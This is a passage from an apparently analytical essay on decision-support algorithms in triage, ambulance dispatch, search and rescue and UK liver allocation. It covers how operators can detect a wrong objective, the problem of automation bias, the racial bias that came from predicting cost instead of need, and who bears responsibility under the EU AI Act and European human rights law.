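DARPA responds that there is no right answer to check against, and that alignment comes on top of medical competence. This is reasonable when medics disagree only about values. But they also disagree about facts, such as which patient will deteriorate first, and researchers can check those judgments against patient outcomes. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a rational person weighs a delegate's shared values against the accuracy of its beliefs and the range of actions open to it. Suppose one algorithm copies a medic's values perfectly but saves six of ten patients because it misses internal bleeding, while another has slightly different values and saves eight. Most medics would probably prefer the second if they knew the results, but they can't learn the results from a test that shows them only the decisions.

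Finally, the patients have not agreed to the profile. Two soldiers with the same wound could receive different priority because their medics have different profiles. Priority already depends on the medic, whom casualties don't choose, but an institution that can set the profile has a new choice and needs a reason for treating the two soldiers differently. DARPA (2025) was still telling prospective contractors, "We need to understand what to align to."

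Asking the public gives potential patients a say, but a majority can still vote against a minority. The kidney survey's respondents were 37 on average and strongly favoured the 30-year-olds. They were also paid online participants, not people waiting for a kidney. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores in practice, and say that a real system should involve patients, donors and hospital staff.

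Their tie-breaking rule limits the harm that either kind of profile can cause. Exact ties are rare in triage, but a hospital could use a profile to choose only among options that fall within a set tolerance of the most lives saved on average. In the example of four patients competing for one bed, the bed would save 0.60 lives on average if it went to the 70-year-old, 0.45 if it went to the 35-year-old, and 0.30 or less if it went to either of the others. With a tolerance of 0.05, the 70-year-old gets the bed whatever the profile. With a tolerance of 0.20, the 35-year-old could get it instead, depending on the profile, but neither of the other two could. The hospital would have to choose the tolerance, but it could publish it before anyone needed the bed.

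## How operators can tell that the objective is wrong

Dispatchers and coordinators can find it hard to notice that a decision aid has the wrong objective, even though they use it every day, because they often learn little about what happens afterwards. When a search fails, nobody may ever find out whether the missing person was still alive when it ended. Ambulance crews hand patients over to a hospital and may hear nothing more. Nobody sees what would have happened if the ambulance had gone to a different caller.

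### Why outcomes reveal so little

Even with complete records, operators would be slow to detect a wrong objective. In the case of the overdue fishing boat, searching north first fails to produce a live rescue 48.8% of the time, and searching south first fails 37.6% of the time. If a coordinator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the planner picks the worse order in such cases, one failure should raise that estimate only to 56%.

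To have a good chance of confirming the difference statistically, a coastguard would need about 300 cases with each order, which would take 60 years at ten such cases a year. Even the better order would fail more than a third of the time, so a coastguard that judged its planner by the latest disaster might well abandon a good one.

Organizations also tend to record the quantity they are already trying to improve. An ambulance service that plans for coverage and then measures coverage will conclude that its planning works, even if another plan would save more patients.

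### How people respond to wrong recommendations

Operators may also accept a recommendation they would have rejected if they had thought about the case on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. In a randomized experiment the report describes, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

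*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
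|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had some reason to trust the suggestions, because the first ten were all correct. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would do that less than 3% of the time, so this one looked far more reliable than it was. The table also compares wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with unaided work, so part of the gap may be there because correct suggestions helped.

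Other research suggests that professionals are less susceptible to automation bias when doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something outside their usual work. When experts did a task that matched their job, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

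Training may help as well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with similar members of the public. The cadets responded more strongly to good reasons for confidence in an aid, such as its error rate and how thoroughly it had been tested, though the experiment did not establish why.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias as mixed, so it is unclear whether emergencies make the bias worse. It recommends measuring the bias by counting how often people abandon a correct initial judgment for wrong advice. An ambulance service could do this in training by asking dispatchers to choose a vehicle before they see the software's suggestion.

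All these experiments used tasks with a known right answer. A wrong objective is probably harder to spot than a wrong answer, because the facts and arithmetic behind the recommendation can still be correct. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that operators agree with an aid's objective.

### When overrides help

Whether overrides improve results depends on how well operators can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of those that operators override, and f the share of right recommendations that they also override. If every override of a wrong recommendation fixes it, and every override of a right one causes an equally serious mistake, the net gain is

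e × h − (1 − e) × f

Suppose operators catch 60% of the wrong recommendations. The better the aid is, the fewer right recommendations they can afford to override:

| Recommendations that are wrong | Right recommendations operators can override before doing net harm |
|---|---|
| 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 2% | 1.2% |

In the Swedish trial of ambulance dispatch, overrides appear to have done net harm, since dispatchers would have chosen correctly more often by always following the software's advice. However, the researchers judged each choice by the patients' vital signs, so they could count a dispatcher as mistaken for sending the ambulance to a patient who was in severe pain or alone. In Copenhagen, dispatchers discounted many cardiac arrest alerts. Whether this did net harm depends on how much worse a missed arrest is than a needless response.

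Overrides are more useful when an aid's mistakes cluster in cases that operators can recognize. A program that always sends the nearest ambulance may be right for most calls in a city but wrong 40% of the time when it sends a village's last available ambulance. Dispatchers who override it only on those calls can do much more good than harm, even if they often misjudge individual calls.

### Changing one input at a time

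An operator who suspects that a program ignores something important can change that one input and see whether the ranking responds. In the fishing boat example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the weather will allow a second sortie. The best order then depends on how likely the swimmer is to survive until then:

| Swimmer's chance of being alive for the second sortie | Chance of a live rescue, north first | Chance of a live rescue, south first |
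|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.509 | 0.576 |
| 0.8 | 0.595 | 0.576 |

A program that maximizes live rescues should switch from south to north when the user raises the swimmer's chance of survival from 0.2 to 0.8. One that maximizes the probability of success (POS) will send the helicopter north at both values. The user should write down the expected result before running the test, because almost any answer can seem reasonable afterwards. If the result doesn't change, the user should try an extreme value, in case the first change was too small to affect the ranking.

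A tester can use paired cases to check how a program ranks people who compete for help. The tester creates two patients who are identical except for one feature, such as age or postal district, and puts both in the queue. If one ranks higher, the tester can make the other gradually sicker until the two tie. The extra illness shows how much weight the program gives the feature.

Testing the program on paired patients helps the people responsible decide what to ask the designers, and it doesn't require access to the program's code. A difference between paired patients does not prove that the objective is wrong. Age may be good evidence about survival, for example, and some artificial pairs could never occur in reality.

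### Replaying past cases

Analysts can also run old cases through the program under a different objective and pick out the cases in which the recommendation changes. They should give the program only the information available at the time. If the recommendations match in 940 of 1,000 cases, experienced staff need to review only the other 60. The staff should compare the two recommendations without knowing which objective produced which, or how the case ended.

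*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes this kind of test of the British score for allocating donor livers. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, who developed the score, simulated the allocation for patients whose records they had not used to build their models. They compared ranking patients by survival without a transplant, by survival after one, and by a score that combined the two.

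A replay can reliably show who would have received help under each objective. It is less reliable at showing who would have lived, because nobody observed what would have happened to the people who were passed over if they had been helped. Analysts have to estimate that, and if they use the program's own survival model, they will repeat its mistakes. A replay also tests only the alternatives that someone thought to include.

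### What choices and overrides imply

Officials who cannot say how much weight they give to different groups may still reveal it when they choose between plans. Suppose an ambulance service is considering two:

| Plan | Urban lives saved per year | Rural lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

Let an urban life count as 1 and a rural life as w. Choosing plan 1 makes sense only if

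2.0 + 0.2w ≥ 1.7 + 0.4w, which gives w ≤ 1.5

The choice of plan 1 therefore implies that a rural life counts for at most 1.5 urban ones, whereas choosing plan 2 would have implied at least 1.5. Plan 1 is compatible with counting everyone equally, since it saves 2.2 lives in total and plan 2 saves 2.1.

A second choice can narrow the range. If the same officials later give up 0.2 urban lives a year to save 0.2 rural ones, w must be at least 1, so it lies between 1 and 1.5. If they instead give up 0.4 urban lives to save 0.2 rural ones, w must be at least 2, which contradicts their first choice. Either they were inconsistent, or something besides the number of lives mattered to them, such as a promise to keep a rural station open.

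Analysts can interpret overrides in the same way. Suppose dispatchers usually refuse to send a village's last ambulance when it would save the current patient less than four minutes, but send it when it would save more than six. They are valuing the village's cover at about five minutes of that patient's time. In the earlier example, where the village had a 5% chance of a high-priority call in the next hour, the expected loss from leaving it without cover was 2.4 minutes. The dispatchers therefore give the village's cover about twice as much weight as the program does.

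Dispatchers who reject the program's recommendations may care more about rural patients, or they may think that the chance of a call is nearer 10% than 5%. To find out which, analysts could show them the call records. If the dispatchers then accept the recommendations, the disagreement was about facts. If they still refuse, the objective may be missing something that matters to them.

The direction of the overrides is also informative. If dispatchers were correcting random mistakes, some overrides would protect the village and others would reduce its cover. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of 18 or more out of 20 overrides protecting the village would be about 1 in 5,000. The search planners who regularly added time to survival estimates also made changes in one direction, which suggested that they considered stopping too early the worse mistake.

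But not every override reflects considered judgment. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital in early 2025 and classed 26.8% as tending to trust AI too much, 41.0% as balanced and 32.2% as resistant. Fatigue from frequent alerts was the factor most strongly linked to the intention to override. The survey measured intentions rather than actual overrides, but it gives reason to ask tired staff about their overrides before building their apparent preferences into a program. Even considered overrides show only what operators want, which can include their prejudices.

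### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Some wrong objectives leave no pattern in the overrides because operators do not notice the problem. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) investigated software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

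Sicker people generally need more care, so cost seemed a reasonable proxy. But Black patients received less care than equally ill White patients. Their care cost $1,801 less a year on average than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, as well as discrimination and lower trust in doctors.

The researchers obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main test was an audit by group, which compared the costs and health of Black and White patients with the same score. Costs were similar: at the middle score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions at the score that qualified patients automatically for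 the program, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

An audit that checked only how well the algorithm predicted its own target would have found almost nothing wrong. Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the bias, because the bias came from what the algorithm predicted.

The team then replayed the selection with different targets. They trained three new models in the same way and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

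| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets are defensible, and each model predicted the other two outcomes fairly well. But changing the target almost doubled the share of Black patients in the group.

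The software referred many patients with lower scores to doctors for a decision, which gave the doctors a chance to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. Doctors saw individual patients, some of whom were sicker than their scores suggested, but the pattern appeared only when researchers compared thousands of patients.

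Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* identifies the maker as Optum, a health services company. Optum called the findings "misleading", saying that health systems use much more than cost to select patients. The enrolment figures are strong evidence against this objection, at least for the hospital in the study, because the other information and the doctors' judgment had made little difference there.

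After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the test on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include such improvements in a future version.

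The audit was published at least four years after the earliest of the affected scores. By then, researchers had known for about two decades that Black patients received less care for the same needs. Until the audit, there was no one who both had access to the scores, the target and the patients' health records and thought to compare them.

### A liver score that counted only five years

In the British case, patients noticed the problem before the program went into use. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant has offered many donor livers to named patients across the country, using a calculation called the Transplant Benefit Score. The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains that the NHS considered giving priority to the sickest patients or to those who would live longest after a transplant, but chose those who would gain the most extra life.

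However, the score counts only the next five years. NHS Blood and Transplant defines it as the estimated five-year survival with a transplant minus the estimated five-year survival without one. An invented pair of patients shows how much this matters:

| Patient's age | Years of life without a transplant | Years of life with a transplant | Gain within five years | Lifetime gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
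| 30 | 4 | 35 | 1 | 31 |
| 60 | 1 | 15 | 4 | 14 |

The scheme was supposed to maximize the years gained, but the five-year calculation puts the 60-year-old ahead of the 30-year-old, who stands to gain more than twice as many. One argument for this order is that the 30-year-old has time to wait for another liver, but that is an argument for helping the sickest first.

In 2015, a patient group warned the designers that the limit "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the warning in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The group could see the problem without data, from a description of what the program would maximize. The designers kept the limit, apparently because only five years of follow-up data were readily available.

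Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, discovered by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. Her liver doctors knew little about the score and could not override it, and there was no appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff told her she would not understand. She found an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, and used it to see how younger patients scored. The Financial Times reported her case in November 2023.

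The following year, a modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues confirmed the effect. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by patient charities, quotes a passage reporting that the score predicted more benefit for some older patients who were not ill enough to join the waiting list than for many younger patients with severe disease. Greater urgency among older patients therefore cannot fully explain the effect. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

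The five-year limit also undermined the score's main purpose. Narayanan and colleagues note that most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant. Survival after a transplant therefore hardly affects the ranking, which mostly reflects how soon patients would die without one. The scheme has probably still saved lives, and they accept follow-up studies that found it saved more than the system it replaced. But a replay limited to five years could not have shown how much longer younger patients would benefit.

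The same score had a different fault that affected people with liver cancer. National reports for its first three years showed that these patients rarely received livers through it, and that they were 1.58 times as likely as other patients to leave the waiting list because they had died or become too ill. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding cancer to simulated patients who did not have it lowered their chance of an offer, because the model predicted that cancer would help them survive without a transplant.

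The score's developers built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using data from different groups, which may explain the strange prediction. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan's team, a reply by Raj and colleagues defends part of the pattern by arguing that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may justify giving some of them lower priority, but it doesn't justify predicting that the same patient would live longer with cancer than without it.

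NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022, more than four years after the launch. The update could correct the error about cancer, which was in the model's predictions, but not how younger patients were scored, because even perfect predictions would have been cut off at five years.

A software mistake took far less time to fix. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, an untested change on 11 September 2019 altered the number of patients who appeared in the matching results. Staff removed the change by 19 September. A sudden change in a program's behaviour is easy to notice, but the five-year limit had worked as designed from the first day.

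A formal review in 2025 addressed the age problem. PSC Support is a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood. Its response, *NLOS*, describes the draft recommendations, which were to stop using age as an unadjusted factor, base priority on need, give patients a way to calculate their scores, and allow appeals. The charity also noted that some previously agreed changes had waited more than five years. In December 2025, more than ten years after the patient group's warning, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the paired-case study, and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation.

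Doctors at each transplant centre still chose who received livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. PSC Support says that this gave them some scope to help patients whom the national score disadvantaged. Analysts could therefore also have tested the score throughout by comparing it with doctors' choices. If doctors consistently gave these livers to younger patients than the score would have chosen, that would have been evidence of what they thought it left out. Analysts would have had to allow for medical reasons, because the two kinds of donor liver do not suit all patients equally well.

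### During an emergency and afterwards

A coordinator in the middle of a search has no time for an audit, but can often tell whether a disagreement with the program is about facts or aims by entering their own best estimates and running it again. If the program now recommends the action they wanted, the disagreement was about facts, and they can check which estimate made the difference. If it still recommends something else, its equations or its objective may be wrong. A coordinator who accepts every probability in the fishing boat example but still wants to search the south first disagrees with the objective, and should override the plan openly without changing the probabilities.

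Operators can make this check only if the software displays its intermediate estimates. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) found that specialist dispatchers were reluctant to accept ready-made suggestions about whom to send. They wanted to see the steps they would have worked through themselves, and thought human oversight was meaningful only if the person doing it had reviewed the information from the call.

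The other tests take longer:

| Test | When it is practical | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Change one input | In minutes, if the software allows a rerun | The operator |
| Compare paired cases | Before launch, or in a quiet hour | Supervisors, clinicians or patients with a calculator |
| Replay past cases | Over days or weeks | Analysts, with experienced staff as reviewers |
| Study repeated overrides | After months of records | Analysts together with operators |
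| Audit outcomes by group | After months or years | Analysts with access to health or survival records |

When software sends an ambulance before the dispatcher has looked at the call, even the quickest test of the objective comes too late for that patient. A service that uses automatic dispatch therefore has to test the objective before launch, with cases such as a call that would take a village's last ambulance, and decide before launch when the software must wait for a person. After launch, dispatchers can help with further tests by recording why they changed an assignment, such as traffic, new information about the patient or the need to protect local cover. Recording a reason should take only a few seconds, since people correct fewer mistakes when correcting them is more work.

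## Who answers for the decision

After a death, investigators can easily identify who accepted or overrode a recommendation, because records usually name that person. The people who shaped the recommendation are harder to trace, and some did their work years earlier.

### The people behind one suspended search

In an invented case, a man falls from a fishing boat at noon, and PSDA predicts he can survive for 7 hours. At 19:30 another sortie would have a 20% chance of finding him, but the mission coordinator believes he is dead and recommends suspending the search. A more senior official agrees. A trawler recovers the man's body the next day, and his watch, which recorded his pulse, shows that he lived until 21:00.

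| Who | What they did | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officials | Allowed searches to end when there is no reasonable chance of survival | Coordinators would interpret "reasonable" differently | Set a probability |
| Designers of the survival model | Reported a single time, when the body's core reaches 28 °C | With a threshold of 25 °C, the estimate would have been 9.3 hours | Show a range |
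| A crewmate | Said that the man wore a light jacket | Only what they had seen | Say how sure they were |
| Headquarters staff who bought and configured the program | Left the threshold off the screen | Coordinators' complaints, and past cases of people found alive after a search | Display the threshold and train the users |
| The mission coordinator | Entered the data and recommended suspension | The report about the jacket might be wrong | Run the model again with warmer clothing |
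| The official who approved the suspension | Ended the active search | Whatever was in the case file | Order another sortie |

The designers knew about the threshold but nothing about this man, and the coordinator, who did know about him, may not have known about the threshold. Headquarters staff dealt with both groups and could easily have put the two estimates side by side, so they arguably bear the largest share of responsibility, although they took no part in the search. If the screen had shown "7 to 9.3 hours" and the coordinator had still stopped at 7.5, much of that share would move to the coordinator.

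### Authority to suspend a search

The US Coast Guard's 2022 manual generally gave someone one level above the mission coordinator the authority to suspend a search. It also required the case file to include the survival model's inputs and results if they played a part in the decision. Under these rules, a second person has to agree before the search ends, and a later investigator can see what both relied on.

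A second person's review helps only if they examine the evidence independently. Suppose coordinators wrongly recommend suspending the search in 100 cases. An official who checks the clothing report, the threshold and the search area might catch 60 of these mistakes, while one who sees only "survival time: 7 hours" might catch 10.

The official's authority depends on training and experience, not solely on position, according to *ACN 071/19* (U.S. Coast Guard, 2019), a notice to the whole service. The notice also ended a requirement to reissue each official's letter of authority when a new commander takes over. A commander can therefore inherit officials whom a predecessor chose, and should share responsibility for keeping them.

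The February 2026 revision of the manual seems to have kept the authority to suspend a search separate from mission coordination. The new training rules that the U.S. Coast Guard issued with it still list mission coordinators separately from officials who can suspend a search. The announcement mentions no change to the level at which those officials sit or to what goes in the case file.

The training rules also created a qualification called SAR Mission Manager for staff who plan and manage searches. Existing watch staff received it automatically and have up to three years, or until they move to a new unit, to complete the requirements. The U.S. Coast Guard had waived its rules on keeping skills current, and gave staff until 30 September 2026 to comply with them again. If a coordinator made a mistake through lack of practice during the waiver, the officials who granted it would be partly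 responsible.

Some limits on a search are outside the command center's control. In January 2026, the Coast Guard suspended its search for people in the water about 400 nautical miles off the Mexico-Guatemala border. Few ships and aircraft could reach the area, according to its notice, *Coast Guard suspends search for individuals in the Pacific Ocean* (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). The official who suspends such a search can answer for how well crews used the available aircraft, but not for how many the service owns or where it bases them.

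### The London ambulance failure of 1992

On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service replaced its paper-based dispatch with software that tracked ambulances and sent the nearest one with as little human involvement as possible. A public inquiry led by Don Page, the head of another ambulance service, examined what happened next and published its findings in *Report of the Inquiry into the London Ambulance Service* (1993).

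The software needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free, but it didn't have this, partly because of radio problems and crews pressing the wrong buttons on their equipment. It sometimes sent two ambulances to one patient, or a distant ambulance when a closer one was free. Patients who were still waiting called again, and error messages filled the dispatchers' screens, pushing older ones out of sight. The extra calls and messages slowed everything down, which caused more mistakes. By the next afternoon, staff had gone back to a partly manual method.

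On 4 November the system stopped completely. A programmer had accidentally left in some code that used up a little of the server's memory every time an ambulance set out, and after three weeks the memory ran out. The backup did not take over, so staff returned to paper.

The memory fault was an ordinary programming mistake. The earlier trouble was a fault of design, and the inquiry concluded that on the first two days the system "did what it had been designed to do". Many people had contributed to that design and to its use:

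- Senior managers set a timetable that the inquiry considered impossible, and gave great weight to price.
- The service accepted the lowest bid, from a group whose software firm had never built an ambulance dispatch system.
- Managers switched the whole of London over at once, with 81 known problems still open.
- They also rearranged the control room, so dispatchers lost their usual places and colleagues as well as their paper records.

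The managers had blamed much of the bad data on deliberate misuse by ambulance crews. The inquiry treated this as at most one cause among many. Newspapers reported that 20 or more people had died because of the failure, but no coroner had attributed a death to it by the time the inquiry published its findings.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He proposed judging each official by what they contributed and what they knew or should have known. Blaming whoever is in charge can mean blaming someone who could not have known about the fault, while blaming the organization as a whole can leave no individual accountable.

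By that standard, several people can each be fully to blame for their own part. A London manager who put the system into service with 81 open problems is still to blame for that decision, even though the programmer also made a mistake. Someone can also bear only a small share of the blame, like the crewmate in the invented search, who gave an honest description.

Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that computers make it easier to avoid blame. Developers can treat bugs as inevitable, users can blame the computer, and suppliers can own a program while refusing liability for what it does.

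Andreas Matthias went further in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and that nobody can fully foresee or control a machine that learns from its own experience. When such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame.

This argument is weak for systems with an explicit objective function. People chose to maximize the probability of success (POS) in SAROPS and to count only five years in the British liver score. The argument is more persuasive for learned models, because nobody intended the liver score to predict that cancer would help a patient survive. But a paired-case test could have found that fault before launch. Even when a designer cannot predict a model's mistakes, releasing it untested is a choice the designer can foresee and control.

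An institution can also close a gap in responsibility by agreeing in advance who will answer for a decision. A ship's captain is accountable for much that happens on board, even without having caused it. An ambulance service could likewise name one senior official to answer for the dispatch objective, provided that official had the power to change it.

John Danaher argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that a responsibility gap can sometimes be welcome. A medic who has to leave one patient to save another may feel guilty for years, even if the choice was right, and could avoid some of that guilt by leaving the choice to a machine. This is a humane reason to use a triage aid, but it cannot excuse the officials who chose the aid's weights, because they had time to think and did not have to look at the patient.

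### When blame falls on the operator

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but the operator, by taking the blame, protects the technology's reputation instead.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, suddenly had to handle a confusing situation. They made serious mistakes, but automation had helped create both the situation and their lack of practice.

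The London managers' complaints about crews fit Elish's argument that operators can take the blame for a system's faults. However, the service's chief executive resigned within days of the launch, and the Cranston Inquiry found systemic causes for the failed Channel search as well as one coordinator's errors. Blame can therefore move upwards, at least when there is a public inquiry, which most failures never get. Elish's cases show that operators are sometimes blamed for a system's faults, but not how often.

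It would also be wrong to excuse operators every time, because some have real control and use it badly, and people who never had to answer for their decisions might take less care.

A dispatcher might follow the software's recommendation to send a village's last ambulance to a minor injury in town, and a villager might then die of a cardiac arrest. If the dispatcher had ten seconds to respond and saw only that this ambulance was nearest, they could have refused but had no reason to, so the main responsibility lies with whoever chose the software's objective. If the screen had shown a warning that this was the village's last ambulance, and the dispatcher knew that the rules required a check, much of the responsibility would be theirs.

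The other dispatcher overrides a good recommendation and keeps the ambulance in the village. The patient in town, whose injury seemed minor, dies of internal bleeding. The override was still reasonable when the dispatcher made it if the call gave no sign of bleeding and the village needed cover. If the dispatcher kept the ambulance back because they disliked the patient's neighbourhood, they would have been wrong to do so even if the patient had survived. A service that had never told its dispatchers how often the software was right would share responsibility for a bad override.

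Both dispatchers should therefore face the same question, which is whether a competent person with the same information, time and training could reasonably have done what they did. In practice, an organization may judge them differently. Suppose a dispatcher thinks that overriding has a 60% chance of being the right choice, and that a failed override will bring twice as much blame as a failure after following the software. With the blame for following a bad recommendation set at 1, the expected blame is

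following: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
overriding: 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

A dispatcher who wants to avoid blame may follow the software even when the patient would be better off with an override. If a failed override brings k times as much blame as wrongly following the software, this dispatcher will override only when more than k/(k + 1) sure that the override is right. That threshold is 67% when k is 2 and 80% when k is 4.

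There is some evidence for unequal blame. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect doctors to the same degree. The cases were imaginary and medical, and real juries hear much more evidence, but dispatchers could reasonably expect similar treatment.

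### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between an AI system's provider, usually the company that develops it, and its deployer, the organization that uses it. The strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess emergency calls, dispatch emergency services, set dispatch priorities or triage emergency patients.

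The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if it listens to calls and alerts the call-taker to a possible life-threatening emergency, but not if it only transcribes calls. Software like the Copenhagen cardiac arrest model would seem to be high-risk. A supplier cannot avoid the classification simply by requiring a person to approve each recommendation.

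Search-planning software is less clearly high-risk. The draft says that emergency services may include search and rescue organizations, so a program that recommends where to send a helicopter could be high-risk. A survival model that helps an official decide when to stop searching is harder to classify because it does not dispatch anyone.

Some aids may also not count as AI. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude some established optimization methods and programs that only follow rules written by people. The linear program in the Sacco Triage Method might therefore fall outside the Act, while a learned model that ranked the same casualties would be subject to it. This distinction makes little sense from the patients' point of view, since either program could have the wrong objective.

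For high-risk systems, the European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires a design that people can effectively oversee. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the deployer has to:

- choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
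- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months;
- suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them.

These duties would help operators notice unexpected behaviour, but a system with a misspecified objective may behave just as everyone expected. Six months of logs could also be too little to reveal the error. The liver score's effect on younger patients took years to document, so a service that wants to audit its objective should keep logs for much longer than the six-month minimum.

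*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for placing the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias mainly on the provider, although software design and working conditions can both cause the bias. A dispatcher needs time to act on a warning in the provider's manual, and only the ambulance service can give them that time.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

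| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Emergency call, dispatch and triage systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Triage systems that are high-risk because they are medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already in use before these dates | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

The last row could give public ambulance services a reason to delay correcting a bad objective. If replacing one counts as a significant change, a service that does so in 2028 would have to meet all the duties immediately, while a service that kept its bad objective could wait until 2030.

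### The right to life in Europe

European human rights law applies to these decisions, whatever software a service uses. Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state must take reasonable steps to protect a person when its authorities know, or ought to know, that the person's life is at real and immediate risk. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that this duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the state.

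The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment Safi and Others v. Greece* (2022) concerned a fishing boat that sank in the Aegean in January 2014 with 27 people aboard, 11 of whom died. The court found that Greece had violated the right to life, both by failing to investigate the sinking properly and through specific oversights and delays in the rescue. But the court described the coastguard's duty as one "of means not of result", which means that a coastguard must make a proper effort but does not break the law just because a search fails.

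The same right covers emergency medicine. PILA's *ECtHR* (2015), a note from an Irish legal network, describes a ruling against Turkey over a newborn baby who died in an ambulance because no hospital had admitted her. The court has since limited such cases to those that go beyond ordinary medical negligence, where the authorities knowingly denied emergency treatment or failed to correct a systemic fault that they knew or ought to have known about.

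One dispatcher's mistake would probably fail this test. An objective that left the same villages without ambulances year after year looks more like a systemic fault, especially if an internal study had reported the problem. A service cannot protect itself by never doing such a study, since the law also covers what it ought to have known. *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* argues that judges cannot settle this on the facts alone. They also consider the burden on the state and how closely its inaction is connected to the harm. A paired-case test costs little, so a court might expect one more readily than a new fleet of ambulances.

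### Negligent searches in American courts

American law protects rescuers more. The US Coast Guard has the power to search for people but generally has no duty to. If it starts a rescue, it can be liable for carelessness that leaves someone worse off. In *United States v. Lawter* (1955), a helicopter crew lifted a woman from the water without securing her properly, and she fell to her death. An appeals court held the government liable.

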